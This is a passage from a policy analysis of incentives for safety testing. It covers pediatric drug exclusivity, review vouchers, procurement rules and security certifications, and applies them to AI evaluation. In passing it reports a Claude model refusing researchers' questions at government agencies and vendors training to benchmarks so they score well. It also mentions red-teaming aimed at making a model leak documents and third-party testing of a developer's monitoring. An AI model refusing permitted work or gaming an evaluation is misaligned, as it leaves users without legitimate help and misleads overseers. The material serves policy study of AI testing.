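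The process begins with a written request from the FDA, often after a company has proposed some studies. The request specifies the condition to study, the number of studies and patients, and the trial design. If the company refuses, it gets nothing, and the FDA can ask a foundation to fund the research (Pharmaceutical Executive, *Kid Tested Government Approved*). If the company accepts, it runs the trials and sends the FDA its reports. It then receives six more months of protection from competition on top of its existing patents or other exclusive rights, which must have at least nine months remaining, according to *Patent and Marketing Exclusivities 101 for Drug Developers*. By the end of August 2010, the FDA had received 610 proposals, issued 394 written requests and granted the extension for 173 drugs (*Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*).

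The company gets the six months even if the drug proves useless or harmful in children. One drug that Li and colleagues studied was a treatment for depression and anxiety. Its maker spent about $50m on eight trials, which failed to show that the drug worked in children. The FDA did not approve it for them, and the label gained a prominent warning about suicidal behaviour. The company still made an estimated $242m from the extension, after tax and the cost of the trials. When FDA advisers recommended suicide warnings for certain antidepressants, most of the data came from trials that companies had run to earn this reward.

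### Why the reward should not depend on the result

A reward only for good results would give companies a reason to avoid tests that might find something. If a developer receives R only when the test finds no fault, its expected gain is

p(L − D) + (1 − p)R = p(L − D − R) + R

where p is again the chance of finding a fault, L the loss avoided and D the cost of knowing. The right-hand side shows that a reward for passing is equivalent to a reward for completion combined with a penalty of the same size for finding a fault. In effect, the government has added R to D.

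Suppose a developer can choose between a thorough test with a 30% chance of finding a fault and a weak one with a 5% chance. L is $100m, D is $20m and the reward is $100m.

| Reward | Gain from thorough test | Gain from weak test |
|---|---|---|
| For completing the test | $124m | $104m |
| For passing the test | $94m | $99m |

If the cost of testing is set aside, a developer rewarded for completing a test prefers the thorough test, while a developer rewarded for passing prefers the weak one.

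Even when rewarded for finishing a test, the developer will choose the weak one if the thorough one costs over $20m more, as with the box-ticking test in the first section. The FDA deals with this by specifying the studies itself, so a company can't earn six months of protection by running a small, easy trial of its own design.

The pediatric reward can also keep its value when a drug fails in children, because the extra six months cover sales to adults. But a trial in children could uncover a side effect that also hurts adult sales, and Li and colleagues did not include that risk in their estimates.

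### What the programme produced

Between 2002 and 2004, companies submitted studies of 59 drugs under the programme, comprising 137 trials and 22,991 children. Li and colleagues report that 20 of the 59 drugs had important label changes as a result. The new labels included a statement that the drug was not effective in children for 12 drugs, new safety information for nine, and a changed dose for five (some labels changed in more than one way). A programme that attracted only trials likely to succeed would not have revealed that the 12 drugs were ineffective in children.

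Sinha and colleagues (2018) studied 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) reports that the 141 trials of these drugs involved 20,240 children and cost companies $4.9bn in total. For 31 of the drugs, at least one study showed that the drug was safe and effective in children. The trials led the FDA to extend the approved age range of 29 drugs and approve three for new uses. They also produced new safety information on 16 drugs.

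The evidence that the reward caused these trials is fairly strong, because the FDA had asked for similar studies without a reward and got almost none. However, this only compares before and after, with no control group of drugs that were not offered the reward. There is less evidence on whether the trials reduced harm. New labels help children only if doctors read them and prescribe differently, and Li and colleagues did not measure the effect on children's health.

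### A reward unrelated to the cost of the test

Six months of protection is worth far more for a popular drug than for an obscure one, although the trials may cost the same. Li and colleagues assume that a company keeps 90% of its listed sales after discounts, spends half of that on making and selling the drug, and pays 30% tax on the rest. On those assumptions, the value of the extension before discounting for time is

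0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7 × ½ × S = 0.1575 × S

where S is the drug's annual sales. The cost of the trials doesn't appear anywhere in the formula. A drug that sells $1bn a year earns about $158m from the extension, whether its trials cost $5m or $50m.

They obtained cost data for nine drugs. The last column below shows how much extra protection would have been enough to cover the cost of the trials, based on their figures.

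| Drug for | After-tax cost of trials | Net return from six months | Extra protection needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid reflux | $6.9m | $507.9m | 2.4 days |
| Depression and anxiety | $34.7m | $242.4m | 23 days |
| High blood pressure | $10.4m | $40.9m | 37 days |
| Bacterial infection | $13.2m | −$8.9m | 18.5 months |

The median net return for the nine drugs was $134m, but they sold unusually well. Five of the nine had sales above $1bn a year, compared with 22% of all 59 drugs. The median drug among the 59 sold about $181m a year, which makes the extension worth about $28.5m by the formula above. That is more than the median after-tax trial cost of $10.4m in the smaller sample, but the gain is much smaller than the median for the nine. Li and colleagues warn that cutting the extension to three months could discourage companies from studying drugs with small profit margins,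 including some that matter a lot for children's health.

The reward was also generous in the later estimates by Sinha and colleagues, who put the median investment at $36.4m and the median net return at $176m. The median ratio of net return to investment was 680%, so for a typical drug the company got back about $7.80 for each dollar it invested. Even the least effective tax credit in the previous section's hypothetical table cost the state only $4.47 per additional dollar of testing.

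Patients, insurers and public health programmes pay for this reward because they wait six months longer for cheap generic copies. The drug Latuda cost $44.85 a unit in 2021, and a generic version cost $0.26 two years later, according to Love, Ress and Cassedy (2023) in *Mismatch between the cost to perform pediatric extension trials and the cost*, a briefing from an advocacy group. They also list an FDA request for a trial of about 50 patients, for a drug on which Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, spent nearly $2bn in 2021. Because the cost of the extension never appears in the FDA's budget, nobody has to compare it with the price of the trial. Love, Ress and Cassedy want the agency to publish both numbers and to consider funding a study directly when the extension would cost far more.

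Sinha and colleagues suggest paying the company a fixed award for each requested study it successfully completes. This would keep the programme's useful feature, payment for a finished and specified test, without tying the payment to sales. The drawback is political, because Congress would have to fund the awards openly.

### Adding a requirement

Because the programme was voluntary, companies could decline to study drugs with little revenue left to earn. The FDA tried to require pediatric studies with a rule in 1998, but opponents successfully challenged it in court. Congress gave the agency the power to require them by statute in 2003, as *Drugs for neglected tropical diseases* recounts. The reward stayed in place. It remained useful because the FDA could require only certain studies of drugs already on the market, but could ask for more in a written request.

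*Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* reports that 768 products received pediatric label changes between 2002 and 2019, 63% under the requirement, 21% under the incentive and 16% under both. The paper concludes that the requirement had the stronger influence. But the two policies apply to different drugs and different studies, so these shares can't show which policy would have more effect on the same drug.

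Required studies can also be slow. *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (2025) examined 117 drugs with studies due by the end of 2024. Only 55% had gained any pediatric information on their labels. New approvals for children took 5.7 years on average, while statements that a drug was not safe or effective in children took 8.3 years. The second average covers only seven drugs, but the gap is consistent with companies being in no hurry to publish bad news. A reward that expires with the patent gives them a deadline, although the study didn't test whether this makes a difference.

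A European Union law requires drug companies to carry out an agreed plan of studies in children, and companies that do so can get six more months of protection. *Regulation (EC) No 1901/2006 on medicinal products for paediatric use*, a commentary on the law, explains that the reward is for conducting the studies and that the company must include the relevant results in its product information. The reward covers only a small part of the cost. *Changing incentives to ACCELERATE drug development for paediatric cancer* cites estimates that the rules cost industry €16.8bn between 2008 and 2015, while the extensions were worth about €926m between 2007 and 2015.

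Rewarding a test that the law already requires leads to little extra testing, because the company would have to run the test anyway. The reward may still speed up testing, improve cooperation or reduce resistance to the law. It makes more sense to reserve rewards for tests that go beyond the legal minimum.

### Priority review vouchers

A priority review voucher rewards a company for developing one drug by speeding up the review of another. The FDA awards a voucher when it approves a drug for certain tropical diseases, rare childhood diseases or threats such as anthrax. The company can sell the voucher or use it for any later drug, which the FDA will then aim to review in six months instead of ten.

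GAO's *Drug Development* (2020), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that the FDA had awarded 31 vouchers by the end of September 2019 and that companies had sold at least 17. Known prices ranged from $67.5m to $350m, but after February 2017 they settled between $80m and $130m. Companies had used 16 vouchers, mostly ones they had bought, on drugs that would not otherwise have qualified for a fast review, for conditions such as HIV, type 2 diabetes and arthritis.

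Unlike with pediatric exclusivity, a company gets a voucher only if the FDA approves its drug. This condition makes sense when the aim is to have more medicines, but it would be a mistake when the aim is to find out whether a product is dangerous.

GAO found only four studies that analysed data on whether vouchers affect drug development, and those studies found little or no effect. *Impact Of The Priority Review Voucher Program On Drug Development* (Hwang et al., 2019) compared drugs for rare childhood diseases, which can earn a voucher, with drugs for rare adult diseases, which cannot. *Rare Pediatric PRV Program Not Linked to Uptick in New Drugs* (Brennan, 2019) reports that the programme was not associated with any increase in the number or rate of new childhood drugs starting clinical trials. But the eligible drugs moved on to the next stage of development faster.

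These two results are consistent if companies discount distant and uncertain rewards. Suppose a voucher is worth $100m and the discount rate is 10% a year. Using invented probabilities, the voucher is worth $4.7m today for a drug with a 10% chance of approval in eight years, and about $50m for a drug with a 60% chance of approval in two years. It therefore gives companies little reason to start a project, but a good reason to hurry if they have a promising drug in late trials.

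Drug companies are more positive. All seven that GAO interviewed said vouchers had been a factor in their decisions, and one called them pivotal. But GAO chose companies that had won, bought or used vouchers, so they were not a representative sample and were not disinterested.

The FDA has also complained about the extra work. A fast review of a drug that isn't a public health priority takes staff away from drugs that are, and 90 days' notice may be too short to find the right reviewers. Companies pay an additional fee, about $2.5m in 2019, but the agency said it can't use that money to hire and train staff quickly. Voucher reviews made up less than 1% of all reviews in any year from 2011 to 2018, but in 2016 the FDA still called for an end to the vouchers (Brennan, 2016, *FDA Calls for End to Priority Review Vouchers*).

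Congress has renewed the voucher programme for rare childhood diseases several times and once let it lapse, in December 2024. A law of 3 February 2026 restored it and allows the FDA to award vouchers until 30 September 2029, according to McGuireWoods' *Will Congress ‘Give Kids a Chance’ by Resurrecting FDA’s Rare Pediatric PRV* (2026). Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026) reports that the agency has since issued the first voucher for a drug approved after the lapse. The law's reporting provisions may eventually produce better evidence on whether vouchers work.

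Temporary programmes can prompt a rush of applications before a deadline. Before applying for a voucher, a company can ask the FDA to confirm that its drug treats a rare childhood disease. Mease, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the first ten years of FDA’s rare pediatric disease*, counted 569 of these confirmations between 2013 and 2022. In 2020, when companies faced a deadline for getting one, the number rose almost fivefold, to 42% of the total. A confirmation requires much less than a finished drug, and the FDA awarded only 38 of these vouchers over roughly the same period. The number of applications is therefore a poor measure of how much work a reward has produced.

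### What a government could offer an AI developer

AI developers don't usually depend on a patent that is about to expire, so governments would have to offer a different privilege. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" for companies that show leadership in safety. These companies would get faster security clearances, simpler regulatory compliance, access to government datasets for safety research and priority in federal purchasing. Arbel doesn't tie these benefits to particular finished tests, so the assessment below is inferred from the drug programmes. It also considers public computing time and quicker permits for data centres as possible privileges.

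A market privilege has to be scarce, or developers won't do anything to earn it. Officials must be able to specify the qualifying test in advance, or developers will choose an easy one. The privilege also shouldn't speed up a system's release so much that no one can act on the test results first.

| Privilege | Scarce? | Test specifiable in advance? | Speeds up a risky release? |
|---|---|---|---|
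| Faster security authorisation | Yes | Yes, for a known government use | Only inside government |
| Government data | Only if withheld from others | Partly | Not directly |
| Public computing time | Yes | Yes, with an expert body | Possibly the next system |
| Quicker data centre permits | Yes, where there is a queue | Yes, with an expert body | Later systems |
| Faster review before release | Only where the law requires a review | Yes | Yes |

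**Faster security authorisation** looks like the best candidate. Before a government agency lets an AI system handle sensitive information, it has to decide whether the system is secure enough, and it has limited staff to do so. Because the agency knows how it plans to use the system, it can more easily specify a relevant test, such as having red-teamers try to make the system leak documents. A faster decision also doesn't bring forward the public release. The main limitation is that this privilege is worth little to a developer that doesn't sell to government. It could also repeat the FDA's problem with vouchers, because moving one company up the queue delays the others.

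If every large developer completed the test, none would be ahead of the others in the queue. The reward would still give developers some reason to complete the test, because one that skipped it would be alone at the back of the queue.

Access to government data is a weaker reward. A government can give the same dataset to ten developers as easily as to one, so the data is scarce only if officials withhold it. If the data is useful for safety research, withholding it from developers that haven't finished a test reduces that research. If it is commercially valuable, developers will want it more, but they may use it to make their systems more capable. Some data also contains personal information that people never agreed to share with AI companies.

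**Public computing time** is easy to measure, so a government can match the reward to the cost of the test and avoid the windfalls of pediatric exclusivity. But it is close to a grant in another form. It would matter most to small developers, since the largest already buy computing on a scale a public programme would struggle to match. Computing for general use could also speed up a race, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues, where cheaper computing can make the outcome less safe. Restricting it to evaluation would reduce this risk but also make the reward less attractive.

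**Quicker permits** for data centres or power connections could be very valuable. If a new data centre would bring in $2m of profit a day, opening it 60 days earlier is worth $120m. The $3m test in the first section needed a reward of only slightly more than $1.4m, so opening one day earlier would have been enough. As with the acid reflux drug, a privilege of fixed length could therefore cost far more than the test. Faster permits would also help the developer build more capable systems sooner. Because permits protect neighbours and the electricity grid, a government should offer only faster processing, not lower standards. A national government can't promise even that where local authorities issue the permits, as they do in many countries.

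**Faster review before release** resembles a priority review voucher and is the least suitable privilege. Governments can offer it only where developers need official permission to release a system. If the reward shortens the review of the system under test, officials have less time to study the results. If the developer can apply it to a different system, as drug companies do with vouchers, careful testing of one system leads to less scrutiny of another. A government could safely promise to finish its paperwork within a fixed time of receiving complete results, which would reduce the cost of delay without reducing the time for testing.

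### Writing the request

All of these privileges depend on a good request. The FDA writes one for each drug, and an AI testing body could do the same for each system. Each request might specify the system version, the testers' level of access, the hours of work, the kinds of attack to try and the raw records to hand over. METR's three-week test of Anthropic's monitoring shows that a request can define the goal and the effort without prescribing every step, which matters because a fixed list of questions would quickly go out of date.

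Timing would be harder than it is for medicines. Nearly half of the trials that Li and colleagues examined took more than two years, and an AI developer may replace its system in less time than that. Officials would have to write a request within weeks and update it when the developer changed the system. They would also need enough expertise to recognize when a developer's proposed test was unlikely to find anything.

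The government should decide whether to grant the reward separately from how to act on the results. In the case of the antidepressant, the company received its six months even though a suicide warning was added to the drug's label. An AI developer whose test uncovers a dangerous capability should likewise get the privilege it was promised, even if the results lead officials to restrict the system. Cancelling the reward would give the next developer a reason to test less carefully, although granting it may look like rewarding a company for building something dangerous.

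## Government purchasing that favours tested systems

A government can encourage AI testing through the contracts it already awards, without creating a new privilege for developers. It can refuse to consider untested systems, give tested ones extra points when it compares bids, or run the tests itself before it pays. Governments have used such rules longest in computer security, where the rules have produced both serious testing and a great deal of paperwork.

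### Three ways to put testing into a contract

If testing is a condition of bidding, a developer that skips the test loses its whole chance at the contract. The reward for testing is therefore

R = q × G

where q is the chance of winning and G the profit from the contract. If testing only earns points, the developer can still bid without it, so the reward is the increase in q multiplied by G. This is usually smaller, but points have one advantage. An entry condition pays the same for any test that satisfies it, while points can pay more for a better test.

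The invented thorough test from the first section costs $3m and is worth $1.6m to the developer, while the box-ticking test costs $0.2m and is worth $0.08m. Suppose the contract would bring $20m of profit and an eligible bidder has a 25% chance of winning it. Under the points system, the thorough test raises that chance by 15 percentage points and the box-ticking test raises it by five.

| Design (invented figures) | Developer's net gain, thorough test | Developer's net gain, box-ticking test |
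|---|---|---|
| Any test qualifies the bidder | $3.6m | $4.88m |
| Points for the quality of the test | $1.6m | $0.88m |

Making testing an entry condition is worth more to the developer than awarding points for it, but leads the developer to choose a box-ticking test. A points system leads it to choose a thorough test, provided officials can tell the two apart. If they can't, they should specify the test themselves, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drug trials in children.

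When the government buyer runs the test, the developer no longer controls how likely the test is to find a fault, and it pays little beyond the cost of any delay. The prospect of an official test can also lead developers to do more testing of their own, because they can fix any faults they find before those faults make them lose the contract. But the buyer needs capable staff and will mostly test for its own uses. A tax agency, for example, has no particular reason to test whether a model helps people make weapons.

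A small share of demand from government can pay for a test, but it takes a much larger share to change when a developer releases its products to everyone. The $3m test leaves the developer $1.4m short. If bidders for a government contract must have the test done, and the developer has a 25% chance of winning, the contract makes up the difference if it would bring more than $5.6m of profit. For a developer that makes $1m a day, that is about 1.5% of annual profit. If the test also delayed a public release by two weeks, at a cost of $14m, the contract would have to bring more than $61.6m, or about 17% of annual profit.

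A developer can also avoid the delay by making a separate version for the government. Anthropic does this with Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The public may learn little about the commercial version from tests of the government one, particularly if the two have different safeguards.

### What buyers of AI require

The main U.S. rule on what AI vendors must show civilian agencies concerns political bias. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a White House Office of Management and Budget memorandum (M-26-04), applies to every large language model that agencies buy outside national security systems. It requires contracts to address two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies, and the memorandum expires in December 2027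 unless the office extends it. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) has made the memorandum mandatory policy for its contracting officers, including those who buy for the nuclear weapons programme.

An agency must ask the vendor for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a card describing the model, system or data, which often includes evaluation scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles

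Large developers already publish most of this, so requiring it probably adds almost nothing. An agency that wants more can choose to ask for the results of bias evaluations, the methods behind them, and whether the vendor uses red-teaming to look for biased outputs. The memorandum doesn't list red-teaming for security flaws or dangerous capabilities among these optional requests.

Two provisions could make the memorandum stronger than this list suggests. Under the first, agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The second, in a footnote, lets agencies count the disclosures when they compare bids, if the invitation to bid mentioned it. But many agencies buy through resellers, and Vought acknowledges that what they can learn then depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. Hickok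 (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and subjecting existing contracts to little scrutiny.

Another memorandum from the budget office, M-25-21 of April 2025, comes closer to requiring tests. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI, such as systems that influence decisions about people's benefits or safety, before they use it. They may or may not pass this duty on to the developer.

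In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. The term limits which uses a developer can forbid and does not address testing.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that federal bodies buy as well as those they build. Before using a system, a department must score its likely impact on a four-level scale and test the data for unintended bias. At the higher levels, it must also get outside experts to review the system. If the software is proprietary, the department must secure the right to inspect and test it, which lets officials check a vendor's claims after the sale, although they still need people who know how. British guidance is lighter and suggests optional questions buyers can ask to find out whether a supplier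 relies on AI.

### A proposal for testing before the award

The Pentagon could go further by testing AI models before it chooses among them. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by one of its fellows, proposes requiring vendors to take part in benchmarking any product they offer to the department. Benchmarking means giving different models the same tasks and comparing their scores. The procurement officers who award the contract would receive the scores, and the department would hold workshops on how to use them.

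The department's own AI Rapid Capabilities Cell would do the red-teaming, because it has classified information about threats and knows how soldiers would use the system. A shared repository would track results across models and over time. Testing would continue after purchase to catch any decline in performance, and some tests would measure people and AI working together. The memo gives the example of a military programme for autonomous air combat, where testing the software alone would not have shown that test pilots often overrode the AI too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

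The memo proposes adding $10m to an existing $10m budget for testing and research, and says that benchmarking an advanced model can cost millions. If one full evaluation cost $2m, the extra money would pay for five a year, with nothing left for the new staff and simulated environments it is also supposed to fund. The department would have to reserve full evaluations for its most important purchases.

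The proposal's main strength is its timing, because developers have the most reason to cooperate before the Pentagon awards a contract. But vendors will train for the benchmark once they know contracts depend on it. The Pentagon could keep some tasks secret, which should be easier for it than for most buyers.

### When the buyer objects to the safeguards

Government buyers can also press developers to drop safeguards. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all restrictions on how the department and its contractors could use the company's model, Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company's training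 and testing of Claude had led it to believe the model wasn't safe for either use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. His department made the designation on 3 March under two laws, and two courts have since disagreed about the result.

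The California court ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for Anthropic's public criticism of it. The court found no evidence that Anthropic could change or shut down a model once the department had it. It also noted that the department and its cloud providers ran their own evaluations of each new Claude model before using it. The government never explained in the record why those evaluations wouldn't catch the hidden biases it said it feared.

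A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that under this law a product can be a risk even if its maker has no bad intentions. The evidence included Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The California court had described a similar incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and found that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported for Law360. Morse (2026), in *The D.C.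 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

This matters for testing because a developer that finds its model unreliable at some task will often forbid that use or train the model to refuse. If doing so can lose it a contract, D, the cost of knowing about a fault, rises. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials made a similar point to the appeals court, arguing that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation.

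The Pentagon's worry has some basis, since a model that refuses an order during a battle could get soldiers killed. Even the California court agreed that the department could buy from another company. The dispute was about terms of use, and the department never objected to the tests themselves. This single case doesn't show whether other developers have weakened their safeguards to avoid the same treatment. However, Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems, but not from Anthropic.

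The case also shows that a buyer's leverage can be much larger than its budget. Government contracts make up less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to a share prospectus described in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Yet Anthropic told the appeals court it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts. Much of this risk comes through other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that contractors that rely on Claude for government work now face legal risk and disruption. But Harris and Cho say the government's actions set off a surge in public use of Claude.

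Arbel cites the dispute as evidence that federal purchasing matters even to the leading developers, and so could reward safety. That follows, but whether it does reward safety depends on what the people in charge of purchasing want. A testing requirement written into law would be harder for one official to reverse than a preference left to each department.

### Cyber Essentials

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme is a simple example of a security certificate tied to government contracts. Since October 2014, central government has required the certificate from suppliers that handle certain personal or sensitive information. It covers five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, control over who can use which accounts, and defences against malware. For the basic level, a company completes a self-assessment questionnaire, which a certification body reviews. The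 higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing of a sample of the company's systems, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* describes.

Uptake has grown steadily, from fewer than 500 certificates a month in January 2017 to just under 3,500 in January 2023, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme process evaluation*. In the year to June 2025, certification bodies issued 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 at the Plus level, according to the UK government. Companies describe their own security to get the basic certificate, and only about a third as many also have it tested to get Plus.

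Critics point out that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in early 2024, less than 1% of the more than five million that could, as The Record reported. That is a poor result for a scheme meant to protect the whole economy, but it is weaker evidence of whether the contract requirement works, because most British businesses never bid for the contracts it covers.

The government's evidence that the scheme works is partly opinion. In Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), 82% of the users surveyed were confident that the controls protect against common threats, and 69% said they had become more competitive after certification. People who have paid for a certificate may well think highly of it, and few of them can know which attacks they avoided.

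The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* states that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than uncertified ones, and concludes that the scheme is working. An earlier comparison of organisations with the same insurance policy found 80% fewer claims among the certified ones, according to CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024).

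Both comparisons have a selection problem, because companies that seek a certificate are probably more careful to begin with. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and careful companies have a 1% chance of making a claim each year while careless companies have a 10% chance. If 95% of certified companies are careful but only 30% of uncertified ones are, the certified group will claim at a rate of 1.45%, which is 80% lower than the 7.3% rate for the others. Holding the insurance policy constant doesn't solve this, since careful and careless companies can buy the same policy.

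The true effect is unlikely to be zero. A 2015 evaluation of the scheme, mentioned in Infosecurity Magazine, found that the controls mitigated 99% of the internet-based vulnerabilities it examined. This is evidence that the controls work when companies apply them, but not that the certificate leads more companies to apply them. The government says that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents involving those suppliers. That comparison is closer to measuring the effect of a purchasing rule, but organisations that require the certificate probably also choose their suppliers more carefully. The best test would track suppliers before and after a buyer began to require the certificate, and compare them with similar suppliers whose buyers didn't require it.

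### Common Criteria and cryptographic modules

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, firewalls and smart cards. From July 2002, American policy allowed national security agencies to buy commercial security products only if the products had passed this or a similar evaluation. The vendor writes a security target, which states what the product protects and against whom, then chooses and pays a laboratory to check the product against it. The traditional grades run from one to seven and measure how closely the laboratory examined the product, so a high grade doesn't mean that the product is hard to attack.

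An evaluation at the middle grades often cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and could take a year or more, by which time the vendor might have a new version on sale. Much of the work was writing and checking documents. In 2006 the congressional auditors at GAO found that the American programme had no performance measures to show whether it improved security.

Vendors controlled the security target, so they could narrow the test. Microsoft's Windows 2000 earned the fourth grade in 2002, but Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist who designed secure operating systems, pointed out that the requirements it met assumed well-managed users with no hostile intentions. They covered accidental or casual attempts to break in but not determined attackers, so the certificate, though accurate, was irrelevant to a computer connected to the internet.

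Critics such as the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson also argued that vendors would look for the most lenient laboratory. In 2008 Anderson and two colleagues, Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch, showed that they could record card details and PINs from two widely used British payment terminals with simple tools, in one case a paper clip. The makers had advertised Common Criteria evaluations, but the British authority had never certified the terminals and the evaluation reports were secret. Buyers therefore couldn't tell what the evaluations had covered, although this doesn't prove that the vendors chose lenient laboratories.

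The American programme later stopped letting vendors decide what an evaluation covers. It now publishes a profile for each type of product that lists the required features and specific tests, and a product must match the profile exactly. It expects laboratories to finish within about six months. Vendors can no longer leave the difficult parts out of an evaluation, but the government has to write a profile before anyone can test a new kind of product.

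The tests for cryptographic modules, the parts of a product that encrypt data, had a fixed scope from the start. The US standards agency NIST and its Canadian counterpart have run the programme since 1995, and American agencies may use only validated modules to protect sensitive information. Accredited laboratories test the modules, and the two governments review the laboratories' reports before issuing a certificate. In an early count by NIST, laboratories had found security flaws in about half of the modules they tested. Vendors had to fix these flaws to get certificates, which is unusually direct evidence that the purchasing rule produced competent tests.

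In recent years, vendors have often waited more than a year for a certification decision, and laboratory fees can exceed $100,000. A certificate also covers only the version tested. If a vendor repairs a newly discovered flaw, the repaired module may lose its validated status, so agencies may have to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a safer one without a certificate. NIST has acknowledged that the process is too slow to keep up with software updates and has been working to automate it.

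Neither scheme guarantees that a product is secure. In 2017 researchers discovered that chips made by the German company Infineon generated encryption keys with a flaw that let attackers work out some secret keys from public ones. Products with these chips had passed evaluation under both schemes. The flaw forced Estonia to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 national identity cards.

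### Self-attestation in the defence supply chain

From the end of 2017, American defence contractors that handled sensitive but unclassified information had to follow 110 security requirements. At first the Pentagon took their word for it. A company in effect promised that it complied when it bid for a contract, and it could meet many of the requirements with a written plan to comply later. In 2019 the Pentagon's inspector general examined a sample of contractors and found that they did not consistently have basic protections, such as strong passwords and a second step at login.

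From November 2020, the department required contractors to score themselves on a scale from −203 to 110 and enter the result in a government database. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired told it the real score was −142. According to the US Justice Department, the company did not correct the entry until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena. It paid $4.6m in 2025 to settle the case.

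A precise score didn't make a contractor's claim any more reliable, because the contractors with the most to hide gained the most from inflating it. The threat of a lawsuit wasn't enough either, because the government usually had no way to know a score was wrong. The MORSECORP case also illustrates the problem of D. Once the company had hired the consultant and had a record of the true score, it could no longer say that it had made a mistake.

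The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which began to appear in contracts in November 2025, adds outside assessors. Its first year relied mainly on self-assessment, and the rule set 10 November 2026 as the date when outside assessment would become a general condition of contracts involving the more sensitive information. The US defence department estimated that more than 76,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment, at a cost of about $105,000 for a small company over a three-year cycle. At that rate, the total would be roughly $8bn per cycle. It is too early to know whether the assessments will reduce data theft. Contractors choose and pay their assessors, as they do under Common Criteria, so some of the same criticisms may apply.

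### Which rules led to real tests

The cryptographic programme produced the clearest evidence of real testing. A public body set the scope, someone other than the vendor examined the product, and the vendor had to correct the faults before it could sell to the government. The early Common Criteria evaluations used outside laboratories but let vendors set the scope, so a product could be tested thoroughly against undemanding requirements. The defence rules set a demanding scope, but nobody checked compliance, and in some cases the result was little more than a number in a database. Purchasing rules therefore seem to need both an outside tester and a scope that the vendor doesn't control.

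By this standard, M-26-04 mostly requires paperwork. The developer supplies the required documents and decides which evaluation scores to include. The Pentagon's own evaluations of each new Claude model and the Federation of American Scientists' proposal are much closer to real testing, because neither depends on the vendor's account of its own product.

Purchasing rules for AI would also have to avoid making agencies choose between a certified old version and a safer new one that is not yet certified. A developer may change its model several times during a two-year contract. The contract could require a short set of automated tests after every update and a full red-teaming exercise only after a major one, and let the developer release urgent fixes before either. Officials would need to define a major update in advance, because a developer could otherwise call every update minor to avoid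 the full exercise.

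## Public ratings, certificates and awards

A public rating lets every buyer compare rival products on the same test, so it can reward any developer with customers, while government contracts reward only developers that want to sell to government. A certificate is a simpler kind of rating that shows buyers only that a product or company has passed, and an award goes to a few companies that do unusually well. These measures cost the government little because the reward comes mainly from customers who switch to the better product.

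### How a rating rewards testing

A rating raises R in the inequality from the first section. Buyers who can see that one system scored better may pay more for it or choose it more often. Researchers may prefer to work for a company their colleagues respect, and investors may see a poor score as a sign of future lawsuits.

A better rating can make a test worthwhile for the developer even if it increases sales only slightly. The hypothetical $3m test left the developer $1.4m short. If the developer makes $1m a day in profit, a better rating would cover that shortfall by raising profit by 0.4% for one year. If the test also delayed the release by two weeks, the rating would have to raise profit by 4.2%.

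Much of this gain comes at the expense of rivals. Once they improve their own scores to win customers back, every company may end up with its old market share and higher testing costs, though the public benefits from the extra testing.

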